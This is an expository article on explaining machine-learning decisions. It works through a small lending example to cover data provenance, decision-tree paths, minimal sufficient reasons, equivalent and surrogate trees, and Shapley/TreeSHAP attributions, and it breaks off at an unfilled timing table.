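# Tracing a model's decision back to its data: decision trees, feature attribution and their limits

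## What it means to trace a decision back to its data

Tracing a decision back to its data means working out how one output of a machine-learning model depends on the information behind it. The output may be a credit score, a flag on a medical scan or the price of an insurance policy. The information includes the facts of the case at hand, the past cases used to fit the model, and the files that supplied both. An applicant may want a trace after a bank refuses a loan, and some laws require the bank to give reasons. Engineers want one when they suspect a fault. Most of the methods come from a research field called explainable AI, or XAI.

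A model here is a function that takes in values and returns a number. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, illustrate the usual vocabulary with a hospital model. The input features are the values that describe a case, such as a patient's age or existing illnesses. The target is what the model should predict, in this example whether the patient dies. During training, a program goes through past cases with known targets and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs come close to those targets. The model can then return an output for a new case whose target is not yet known.

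A model's output is an estimate, and a lender needs a further rule, such as a cut-off, to turn it into a yes or a no. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who work on machine-learning systems. An engineer at one bank guessed that the bank had about a hundred times as many rules as models. When a lender has that many rules, the reason for a refusal may lie outside the model.

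### A small lending example

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants who received loans. Each record lists two yes/no input features (late payments and high debt) and whether the person later defaulted.

| Late payments | High debt | People | Defaults | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
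| All | All | 100 | 22 | 0.22 |

A very simple model trained on these records predicts a new applicant's risk of default as the share of past applicants with the same two answers who defaulted. The applicant whose prediction we want to explain has late payments and high debt, so the model gives a risk of 0.60, well above the overall default rate of 0.22.

Even this small table makes it hard to say how much of the 0.60 is "due to" debt. High debt is associated with no extra risk among people without late payments, but with three times the risk among late payers. Half of the late payers have high debt, compared with one in six of the rest, so the two input features also tend to occur together.

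### Reading a model and explaining one afterwards

Anyone can check the lending model by finding the right row. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, puts such models under "interpretability by design", which means restricting the training procedure to models that people can read. Decision trees also belong in this category. A tree sends each case through a sequence of simple tests, and one can explain its output by listing the tests that led to it. Molnar would call a model entirely interpretable only if it is very small, such as a very short tree.

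A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of multiplication by learned weights. A single output can take millions of multiplications, so nobody can follow the route from input to output by eye. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which a second procedure examines the model after training. Many such procedures alter the inputs and summarise how the outputs change, without using the model's internals. A common summary is an attribution, a set of scores, one per input feature, that divides credit for one output among the inputs.

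The objection to this is that the explanation is separate from the model and may be wrong about it. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) repeats the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that post-hoc methods only approximate a model's logic and can mislead, so people should prefer models they can read for high-stakes decisions. Rudin also argued that such models can perform about as well as opaque ones, given well-processed data and meaningful input features. Her argument is therefore stronger for loans than for scans, because a debt ratio means something on its own and a single pixel does not.

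The objection also applies to some post-hoc methods more than others. If an analyst changes one input and runs the model again, the new output is exact, however opaque the model. The objection applies more to attributions, which Molnar describes as a kind of model on top of the one they explain. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each must settle, for example, what it means for an input to be absent and what to compare the case with. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5. Attribution scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the choices behind them.

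### Four questions inside "why?"

Disagreement also arises because people who ask "why?" want different things. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts requests for explanation by whether they concern the data, the model or a single decision. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world that produced the data, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one decision. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish crediting input features from crediting training records or a model's internal parts. Together, these distinctions separate four questions about the applicant's 0.60: which inputs the model used, how the inputs would have to change to alter the output, which training records shaped the output, and what causes defaults in the real world.

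For a readable model, one can see which inputs it used by following the computation. The lending model looks up both answers, so it used both. For an opaque model, the usual test is to remove or replace an input and watch the output, but the result depends on the replacement. The word "used" is also ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, although normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model therefore corrects the pressure reading for age. Changing only the age entry changes the output, which suggests that the model based its diagnosis on age. Yet when the correction is perfect, the outputs across real patients are unrelated to age. Both observations are correct, so an analyst has to say which of them "used" refers to.

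Finding out which input changes would alter the output is much easier, because one can submit the altered case and read the result. With low debt instead of high, the applicant's risk would be 0.20. Without late payments, it would be 0.10. These are counterfactuals, statements of what the output would have been if a given input had been different. The drops of 0.40 and 0.50 can't be each feature's share of the output, because they add up to more than the whole output of 0.60. Counterfactuals can also understate a feature's role. Under a rule that refuses anyone with late payments or high debt, changing either one alone would leave this applicant refused, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither mattered.

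Leave-one-out measures a training record's influence by deleting the record, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. Deleting one of the twelve defaulters in the applicant's group changes the model's output to 11/19, about 0.58, while deleting one of the eight who repaid changes it to 12/19, about 0.63. Deleting any one person from the other three groups doesn't change this applicant's result. This is quick with 100 records and a model that only counts. A large network needs a full training run for each record, and Zhang and colleagues note that many later methods approximate leave-one-out with less computation.

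Rerunning or retraining the model will not show what causes defaults. Heavy debt may push people into default, or losing a job may lead to late payments, borrowing and default alike. The table, and therefore the model, could look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires either an intervention, such as relieving the debts of randomly chosen borrowers and comparing their defaults with everyone else's, or stated assumptions about what causes what, which researchers often draw as a causal graph. A readable model does not help here. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) points out that training makes a model predict with little error, and that transparency about how it does so is not causal understanding. Haufe and colleagues note that treating a symptom may change a model's output without changing the disease. Similarly,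 lower debt would cut this applicant's score to 0.20 whether or not it made repayment more likely.

Lenders also cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Leest and colleagues heard about the same problem in other settings, where acting on a prediction hides what would have happened otherwise. Two of their seven groups deliberately did not act on a small share of cases to find out, but two others could not do this because of regulation or business risk.

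Karimi goes further and argues that a true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering any question of explanation. The necessity is less surprising given that Karimi defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true causal model. Still, the framing highlights a difference between studying a model and studying borrowers. The model is a program, so anyone with access can repeat an experiment on it as often as they like, but few people can do that with borrowers.

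### From raw records to input features

All four questions start from the values that reached the model, but those values were produced from other data. To label an applicant "high debt", the lender divides monthly debt payments by monthly income, two fields from two sources, and compares the ratio with a limit. "Late payments" comes from a program that searches a credit file for overdue accounts. A full trace therefore also needs data provenance, which *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines as the record of where data came from and how people and programs processed it, including the computation of input features. Some tools keep this history only for whole files, but the system in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) keeps it for each record, the level of detail an applicant with a complaint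 would need.

Suppose the late payment in the applicant's file belongs to a stranger with a similar name. The correct input is "no" and the correct output is 0.10, yet every explanation of the 0.60 would still be accurate. The row for late payments and high debt holds 0.60, and the risk without late payments would be 0.10. Neither statement reveals the mistake, because both are based on the "yes" that the model received. The explanations would not reveal an error in the debt ratio either. If the lender's limit is 0.40, payments of 900 on a recorded income of 2,000 give a ratio of 0.45, which is high. If the true income is 3,000, the ratio is 0.30 and the risk should have been 0.20.

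Mistakes in the raw records are common. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of respondents who managed to check their credit reports found what they considered to be at least one error, and 27% found one concerning their debts. The US National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) cites an older Federal Trade Commission study that found verified errors in the reports of one in five consumers and serious errors in those of one in 20.

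The records can also be right while the input features are wrong. In its *Consent Order* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, found that this happened at Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus. On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that ran scoring models. Some date-dependent input features, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, were then calculated relative to a fixed date instead of the current one. Ordinary scoring models ran on the wrong values for about three weeks. By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 saw a drop of 25 points or more. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

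Equifax (2022) had earlier stated that the information in credit reports did not change, that fewer than 300,000 consumers saw a shift of 25 points or more, and that a shifted score did not necessarily harm a consumer's application. *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), an article in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reported that the fault may have affected about 12% of scores. The statement about credit reports matters most for tracing, because a consumer who checked the report would have found nothing changed by the fault, and an expert who checked the scoring formula would have found nothing wrong. Only someone who recomputed the input features from the report and compared them with the values the model had received could have found the error.

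Faults of this kind also affect training records. One team told Leest and colleagues that a filter in its data processing had excluded a quarter of the data, and that it took some months to notice. If such a filter had dropped four of the eight people who repaid in the applicant's group, the lending model would have learned 12/16 and would output 0.75. Leave-one-out would not reveal this because it can only delete records that are in the training data.

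In practice, provenance is often missing, or it is recorded but nobody looks at it. An engineer at a bank described input features built from other features over many steps, with no obvious way to see how the final table was produced. In five of the seven focus groups, the teams had no systematic overview of how data moved through their systems. One of those teams spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the intake of source data. The team had recorded the version of every configuration, but had not automatically matched the versions to the time the outputs shifted.

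## Reading a decision off a single decision tree

In a decision tree, the tests that a case passes through form its decision path. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. A program chooses the tests during training, and its choices determine which input features appear in any case's path.

### How a program grows a tree

The program usually builds a tree greedily. It finds the test that best divides all the records, splits them by the answer, and repeats the search within each part without revising earlier choices. It stops splitting a group when all its records have the same outcome, when no test helps, or when the tree reaches a size limit. For a numerical feature such as a debt ratio, the program also tries different cut-offs.

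A common measure of "best" is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* defaulted, it is

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p).$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two random draws from a group have different outcomes. It is 0 if everyone repaid or everyone defaulted, and it peaks at 0.5 when half defaulted. The program scores a test by averaging the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their sizes.

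In the lending table, 22 of 100 people defaulted, so the impurity before any split is 2 × 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.343. There are two candidates for the first test:

| First test | People who answer "no" | People who answer "yes" | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 6 of 60 defaulted (0.180) | 16 of 40 defaulted (0.480) | 0.300 |
| High debt | 9 of 70 defaulted (0.224) | 13 of 30 defaulted (0.491) | 0.304 |

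The test for late payments is narrowly better, so the program splits on it first. Among the 60 people without late payments, splitting on debt would give two groups with the same default rate of 0.10, so the program stops there. Among the 40 late payers, splitting on debt gives groups with default rates of 0.20 and 0.60 and lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.40. The finished tree, Tree A, has three leaves, with default rates of 0.10 for no late payments, 0.20 for late payments with low debt, and 0.60 for late payments with high debt.

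Impurity is useful even though the lender cares about wrong predictions, because a split can make progress without reducing the number of errors. Suppose the program counted errors instead, predicting the more common outcome in each group. With no split, it would predict that everyone repays and make 22 errors. It would still make 22 after a split on late payments (6 + 16) or on debt (9 + 13). A greedy program would therefore stop, although the two tests together reduce the errors to 18. Impurity reflects the partial progress made by a single split. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is a workaround for greedy methods, and that programs that search over whole trees do better by maximising accuracy directly.

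### What a path guarantees

Our applicant follows the branch for late payments, then the branch for high debt, and reaches the leaf with 0.60. This path gives a rule that any applicant with late payments and high debt gets 0.60, whatever else is true of them. Unlike an attribution, the rule is guaranteed to be exact, and anyone who has the tree can check it by hand.

However, the rule does not divide the 0.60 between the two tests, which takes a further method. It shows that the conditions on the path are enough to produce the output, but some of them may be unnecessary.

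Suppose the program had put debt first. The resulting Tree B has four leaves, but it gives every applicant the same output as Tree A.

| Applicant | Path in Tree A | Path in Tree B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, low debt | No late payments | Low debt, no late payments | 0.10 |
| No late payments, high debt | No late payments | High debt, no late payments | 0.10 |
| Late payments, low debt | Late payments, low debt | Low debt, late payments | 0.20 |
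| Late payments, high debt | Late payments, high debt | High debt, late payments | 0.60 |

Debt did not affect the score of the applicant in the second row, because everyone without late payments gets 0.10. But someone who read the path in Tree B would probably conclude that debt did affect it.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

Logicians have a definition that removes this kind of padding. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk, states it as follows. Let κ be the model and *v* the case. A set *X* of features is sufficient if

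$$\text{for every possible input } x:\quad \text{if } x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \in X,\ \text{then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

If those features keep the case's values, the output stays the same however the other features vary. The set is a minimal sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient.

For a tree, such a reason is easy to compute. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) start with the features on the path and let them vary one at a time. If the input can then reach a leaf with a different output, they put the feature back; otherwise they leave it out. For the applicant with high debt and no late payments in Tree B, the output remains 0.10 when debt varies, so debt drops out. Letting late payments vary can change the output to 0.60, so that feature stays. For our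 own applicant, both features stay in both trees.

Izza and colleagues then measured how common redundant paths are. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, one of them a commercial tool marketed for its interpretability. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the commercial tool's trees contained at least one unnecessary feature, compared with 46.9% in the other program's trees. On a lending dataset, the commercial tool's figure was 73%. All 24 example trees they list from textbooks and papers had at least one redundant path. In one deep tree for thyroid disease, a path had a length of 40, although five or six features were enough to determine the output.

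Even in four published trees that researchers had optimised to be small and accurate, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. Izza and colleagues also proved that for some rules, every tree has redundant paths. One is the previous section's rule, which refuses anyone with late payments or high debt. If the tree tests late payments first, a person with only high debt gets the path "no late payments, high debt", although high debt alone guarantees refusal. If it tests debt first, the path for a person with only late payments is redundant instead. With *m* alternative grounds for refusal, some path must contain all *m* features when one would be enough to guarantee refusal.

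The same rule shows that a path can leave out a reason. Our applicant has both late payments and high debt, and either is sufficient for refusal. A tree that tests late payments first refuses the applicant without testing debt, so debt doesn't appear in the path. If the applicant got the late payments removed from the record, the lender would still refuse because of the debt. A list of all minimal sufficient reasons would have shown the applicant both problems from the start.

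The answer also depends on which output we are explaining. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 0.15, late payments alone are enough to refuse our applicant, even though the score of 0.60 requires both features.

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not regard trees as interpretable if that means having short explanations. This seems too strong. A redundant path still guarantees the decision, and in their experiments removing the redundancy took well under a second per tree on average. The percentages also count paths rather than the people who follow them. In Tree B, half of the paths are redundant, but 60 of the 100 applicants follow them; in another tree, hardly anybody might take the redundant paths. The definition also covers "every possible input", which includes combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in a job, and a feature may count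 as necessary only because of them. An analyst can exclude such combinations, but has to know what they are.

### Many trees for one function

Trees A and B return the same output for every possible input. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent. A lender would normally deploy only one of them, and the outputs give no reason to prefer either.

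The choice of tree matters when someone interprets its structure. Gini importance, a popular summary, measures each feature's importance by how much impurity its tests remove. In Tree A, late payments get 0.043 and debt gets 0.032. In Tree B, debt gets 0.039 and late payments get 0.036, so the ranking flips even though no applicant's score has changed. McTavish and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the target is "yes" only if two independent coin-flip features are both "yes". Whichever feature the tree tests second gets twice the importance of the other. Measures that use only the model's outputs avoid this problem.

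Missing values can also make a tree's path impossible to follow. If a file lacks the debt figure, a reader of Tree B can't get past the first test, even for an applicant without late payments, whose output is 0.10 whatever the debt. McTavish and colleagues simplified trees into logical rules that avoid this problem. When they deleted half of all feature values at random, the rules gave a definite answer for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as path-following did, depending on the dataset.

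Equivalent trees are common in practice. The researchers listed every tree with at most three tests per path that came close to the best achievable score on COMPAS, a dataset about whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison. On average, they found 12,785 such trees, which computed only 2,135 different functions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, criticise the method behind these counts. The method reduces each tree to a shortest logical formula, which can take exponentially long, and in some software it could fail to recognise two equivalent trees. They prove that a much faster check exists. A simple version compares each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other. The trees are equivalent if every pair of leaves that some input could reach has matching outputs. For Trees A and B that means checking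 12 pairs. The criticism hardly weakens the finding that equivalent trees are common, because missed matches would inflate the number of distinct functions.

The remaining 2,135 functions are arguably the greater worry, because their scores are nearly the same but they disagree about at least some possible people, and each has its own paths. A path through the deployed tree accurately describes that tree, but an equally good tree might have produced different reasons or a different decision.

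### One record can change the first test

A small change in the training data can lead a program to build a different tree. In the lending table, four of the 20 people with late payments and low debt defaulted. If one of those four had repaid, the weighted impurity would be 0.296 after a split on late payments and 0.289 after a split on debt. The program would therefore split on debt first, and if it kept splitting, it would build a tree shaped like Tree B.

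The outputs would barely change. The predicted risk for the 20 people with late payments and low debt would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, and everyone else's would stay the same. Yet all 100 people would have a different first test, and debt would appear for the first time in the paths of the 60 without late payments. Anyone who had read Tree A as evidence that late payments are "the main factor" would have to withdraw that conclusion because of one other person's loan.

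Near-ties like the one built into this example are not rare. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), which covers the use of trees in physics, warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree. With enough data, the different trees perform equally well, so the instability affects the explanation more than the predictions. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes how a hospital team that retrains a model as more patients' records come in may get a notably different tree. The paper proposes a way to measure the difference between trees and to train more stable ones.

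*Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) examined trees that predict how long it takes until an event such as death. It found that noise in the training data affected optimised and greedy trees in similar ways, and that the optimised ones were generally slightly more stable. This is mildly reassuring, because an exhaustive search for the best tree has more ways to fit the quirks of a sample. A lender can run a simple check on its own tree by retraining it on random resamples of the records and counting how often the first few tests stay the same.

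### How accurate small trees are

This assumes that the tree is good enough to use. Greedy trees often have to grow large to predict well, and a path with 40 tests is hard to read. "Optimal" trees, which a program finds by searching all trees up to a size limit, can predict well while staying small.

The largest comparison so far, by van der Linden and colleagues, used 109 public datasets with yes/no targets. On records held back from training, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by an average of 1.3 percentage points with at most three tests per path, 1.6 with four and 1.7 with five. Greedy trees without a depth limit did slightly better than optimal trees with five tests per path, but were five times as large. On one dataset, about electricity, an optimal tree with eight leaves roughly matched a greedy tree with more than a hundred. The main benefit of optimal trees is therefore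 that they reach the same accuracy with a shorter tree, which makes a decision easier to trace.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether optimal trees were better than greedy ones. Van der Linden and colleagues concluded that this was mainly because some studies limited greedy trees to the same depth as optimal trees and others did not. They also found that optimal trees are no more prone to fitting noise than greedy trees if their size is tuned.

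The search used to be feasible only for a few hundred records. In the same group's tests on artificial data, it now takes minutes at most for 100,000 records with 250 yes/no features and four tests per path. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) reports that in near-optimal trees, the closer a split is to the leaves, the more often it is the one a greedy program would have picked. Thorough search therefore helps mostly near the top of the tree, and concentrating it there can save more time.

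Another way to gain accuracy is to put a small linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed output. *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025) found that these trees can be more accurate than classic optimal trees of the same maximum depth, although computing them is very slow. The formulas also weaken the guarantee, because two applicants who follow the same path can get different scores.

These studies mostly compare trees with other trees, and the tables in the largest study have at most 50 features. McTavish and colleagues note that well-optimised single trees can approach the accuracy of tree ensembles, which combine many trees and are often the best models for such tables. This is a reason to try a small tree first on tables like the lender's.

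### Trees that imitate another model

A lender that already has an opaque model may want to explain it without replacing it. One approach is to train a decision tree, often called a surrogate, to imitate the model. A program runs the opaque model on many cases and records the outputs. It then grows a tree to predict those outputs rather than what the borrowers actually did.

The tree is usually judged by how closely it agrees with the model on cases that were not used to grow it. For yes/no decisions, this is the share of cases in which the tree and the model decide alike. For scores, it is typically the average squared difference between the two, or the share of the variation in the model's scores that the tree reproduces. Accuracy in predicting real defaults is the wrong measure, because a good imitation also copies the model's mistakes.

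Even a tree that agrees closely with the model can give the wrong reasons. Suppose the opaque model refuses exactly those people who have both late payments and high debt, 20 of the 100 in the table. A tree with a single test, which refuses everyone with high debt, agrees with the model on all but the ten people who have high debt and no late payments. Like the model, it refuses our applicant, and it gives "high debt" as the reason. But if the late payments in the applicant's file belonged to somebody else, correcting them would reverse the model's decision, and the tree doesn't show this. The 90% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, since a tree that approved everyone would agree on 80%.

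A second test would fix this tree, but even a tree that agrees with the model on every available record can test an input that the model ignores. Suppose the model uses payday loans instead of debt, and the people with payday loans in the lender's records are exactly those with high debt. A tree that tests late payments and debt would match the model on all 100 people. Only someone with high debt and no payday loan, or the reverse, could reveal the difference. An analyst can invent such cases and run the model on them, but then the agreement score depends on which invented cases the analyst includes.

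Two models are predictively equivalent if they agree on every possible input. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev observe that this can hold between any two models, for example a tree and a random forest, an ensemble whose trees vote. A tree equivalent to the original model would have the same minimal sufficient reasons, because these depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. The order of its tests would still reveal nothing about how the original computes, just as Trees A and B compute the same function with their tests in different orders.

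Such a match is harder to prove for a neural network. According to Marques-Silva's summary of the field up to 2022, computing a single sufficient reason was manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees but not for neural networks. An analyst will usually know only that the imitation agrees with the network on a sample of cases, and the sample may not include cases that would show the imitation's reasons to be wrong.

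## Splitting a tree model's output among its inputs

A tree ensemble sends each case down hundreds or thousands of paths, one per tree, which is too many for anyone to read. The usual substitute is an attribution, which gives each input a score so that the scores add up to the difference between the case's output and the average output. Fast algorithms can compute these scores exactly for trees, but the most widely used version can give different scores for two trees that compute the same function.

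### Models made of many trees

The two main types of ensemble are random forests and boosted trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the records, usually considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and averages the trees' outputs. Boosting trains trees in sequence, each on the errors the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs.

Suppose the lender's first boosted tree tests only late payments. It returns 0.40 for our applicant, because 16 of the 40 late payers defaulted. A second tree, which tests only debt, predicts the remaining errors. These average +0.13 among people with high debt, so the sum for our applicant rises to 0.53. A third tree that tests both features could add the remaining 0.07 to reach 0.60. In practice, boosting programs shrink each tree's correction, so they need many more trees.

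*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses test models with up to 10,000 trees. One of them predicts Californian house prices using 1,000 trees, averaging about 3,700 leaves each. Each prediction follows 1,000 paths of up to 16 tests. The combined list of tests would still guarantee the output, as one path does in a single tree, but it would run to thousands of lines. One path alone would explain little, because a leaf in a boosted tree holds only a correction to what the other trees return.

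Boosted trees were long the default choice for tables of data. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, cites a 2022 benchmark in which tree ensembles outperformed deep neural networks on such data. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark, found that boosted trees were still strong, but that neural networks had caught up when given more computing time and combined into ensembles. On smaller datasets, the best results came from foundation models, which are networks trained in advance for use on many different tables. *OmniTabBench* (2026) still describes boosted trees as a strong competitor. A lender can therefore no longer assume that trees will be the most accurate option, but their structure still gives them an advantage for tracing decisions, because it makes exact attribution practical to compute.

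### Scores for a model and scores for a case

Gini importance, from the previous section, describes a whole model, so it can't explain an individual refusal. In Tree A, debt has positive importance, although it makes no difference to applicants without late payments. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), who worked at the US lender Discover, point out in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that US lenders must tell refused applicants the main factors behind the decision. To do this, lenders need an attribution for each applicant's case. Averaging the sizes of these attributions over many cases gives an importance score for the model, but nobody can recover the individual attributions from the average.

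### Following the output down the path

The simplest attribution for a tree comes from unpublished work by Ando Saabas. At each point on the path, it takes the average output of the training records that reached that point, as if the tree ended there. Each test changes this average, and the method credits the change to the feature tested.

In Tree A, the prediction for our applicant starts at the overall default rate of 0.22. The test for late payments leads to a group with a rate of 0.40, so late payments get +0.18. The test for debt leads to the leaf with 0.60, so debt gets +0.20. The two scores add up to 0.38, the difference between 0.60 and 0.22. In an ensemble, each input's score is the sum or average of its scores across the trees.

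The weakness of this method is that it assigns credit only in the order the tree tests the features. The tree in the earlier example returns "yes" only if two independent coin-flip features are both "yes". For a case with two "yes" answers, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1, so the second feature gets twice the credit of the first, although they play identical roles.

The order can also determine whether a feature gets any credit. Both trees output 0.10 for an applicant with high debt and no late payments. In Tree A, this applicant's path tests only late payments, so they get −0.12 and debt gets nothing. In Tree B, the debt test raises the average to 0.43 and the late-payment test then lowers it to 0.10, so debt gets +0.21 and late payments get −0.33.

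### Averaging over every order

The obvious remedy is to consider every order and take the average. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in the early 1950s as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a model, one needs a value function *v*, which states what the output counts as when only a set *S* of features is known. The Shapley value of feature *i* among *n* features is then

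$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where *N* is the set of all features and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The bracket is the change in value when *i* becomes known after the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. With two features, each is first in half of the orders, so both fractions are 1/2.

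Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the value with everything known and the value with nothing known.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always change the value by the same amount get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of value functions are the sums of the separate scores. This allows a program to score an ensemble one tree at a time.

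These axioms determine how to compute the scores from a value function, but not which value function to use. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, has two versions with different value functions. Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent version as the most widely used in practice. To find the value of a set of known features, this version starts at the top of the tree. When a test concerns a known feature, it follows the branch the case takes. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training records that went each way.

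For our applicant in Tree A, the four possible sets have these values:

| Known features | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Late payments | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 | 0.40 |
| High debt | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both | The leaf's output | 0.60 |

If late payments come first, they add 0.18 to the value and debt then adds 0.20, as in the path method. If debt comes first, it adds 0.08 and late payments then add 0.30. Averaging the two orders gives late payments a score of (0.18 + 0.30)/2 = +0.24 and debt a score of (0.20 + 0.08)/2 = +0.14.

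The total is still 0.38, but the ranking has reversed. Most of the extra risk comes from having both problems together, and the path method assigns all of that joint risk to the feature tested last. The Shapley value divides it between the two features, so each gets 0.375 in the coin-flip example.

Removing the late payments would lower this applicant's risk by 0.50, not by 0.24 or 0.18, so neither set of scores predicts the effect of a change.

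When a boosted model predicts a yes/no outcome, its trees usually add up log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the scores are in the same units. A risk of 0.60 corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. A score of +0.24 from such a model would add 0.24 to the log-odds, not 24 percentage points to the risk.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every set

The formula covers every set of features, and a table with 54 features has about 18 quadrillion such sets. TreeSHAP avoids listing them by working through each tree one leaf at a time.

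1. On the way down to a leaf, the program multiplies the shares of training records that took each branch. The product times the leaf's output is the leaf's contribution when nothing is known.
2. For each feature on the path, the program records a multiplier, which says how the contribution changes when that feature becomes known. If the case passes the path's tests on that feature, the multiplier is 1 divided by the share at those tests. If the case fails any of them, it can't reach the leaf and the multiplier is 0.
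3. The leaf's contribution for any set of known features is its starting contribution times the multipliers of those features.

For our applicant, Tree A gives:

| Leaf | Share of records | Output | Contribution, nothing known | Multiplier, late payments | Multiplier, debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| Late payments, low debt | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0 |
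| Late payments, high debt | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 0.22. If only debt is known, the program uses the last column and gets 0.06 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.30, as before.

This already saves a lot of computation, because a feature that isn't on the path to a leaf has a multiplier of 1 and gets no credit from that leaf, so the program can ignore it there. But a deep tree may still have 14 different features on one path, which makes 16,384 sets of those features.

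The second saving works because the Shapley weights depend only on how many features a set contains. The program keeps one running total for each set size, so 14 features need 15 totals. For the last leaf in the table, the totals are 0.12 for no known features, 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54 for one, and 0.60 for two.

To score late payments, the program removes their multiplier from the totals. This leaves 0.12 for the empty set and 0.24 for debt alone, which average 0.18. Including late payments multiplies each of these by 2.5, which adds 1.5 times the original amount, so their score from this leaf is 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.27. The other two leaves contribute −0.06 and +0.03, which brings the sum to the +0.24 found earlier.

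The number of steps needed to update and remove the totals grows with the square of the path's length. The time for one case is therefore proportional to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. This makes the calculation manageable for most models, unlike the full formula.

### Faster algorithms

Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation needed for deep trees. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, some of the faster methods need a preparation step in which computation grows exponentially with depth. Another, Linear TreeSHAP, avoids this but introduces rounding errors.

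*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* replaces the running totals with an integral. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A feature with multiplier *q* then contributes an average factor of 1 − *p* + *pq*, and a leaf's average contribution is a product of such factors. Averaging the result over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives exactly the Shapley weights. For late payments and the last leaf in the table, this is

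$$0.12 \times (2.5 - 1) \times \int_0^1 (1 + p)\,dp = 0.12 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 0.27.$$

The expression inside the integral is always a polynomial, so a program can integrate it exactly by evaluating it at a few well-chosen values of *p*. Here a single value, 0.5, is enough. In general, the program needs half as many values as there are different features on the longest path, rounded up. In the experiments, eight values gave results as accurate as single-precision arithmetic allows, even for much deeper trees. With the number of values fixed, the work at each point in the tree no longer grows with depth, and the calculation suits processors that perform the same operation on several numbers at once.

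Wettenstein and colleagues compared the method with existing programs on 12 models built with XGBoost, a popular boosting library. These were the times, in seconds, to explain 1,000 cases with three of the largest models:

| Model | TreeSHAP, CPU | New method, CPU | GPUTreeSHAP, GPU | New method, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
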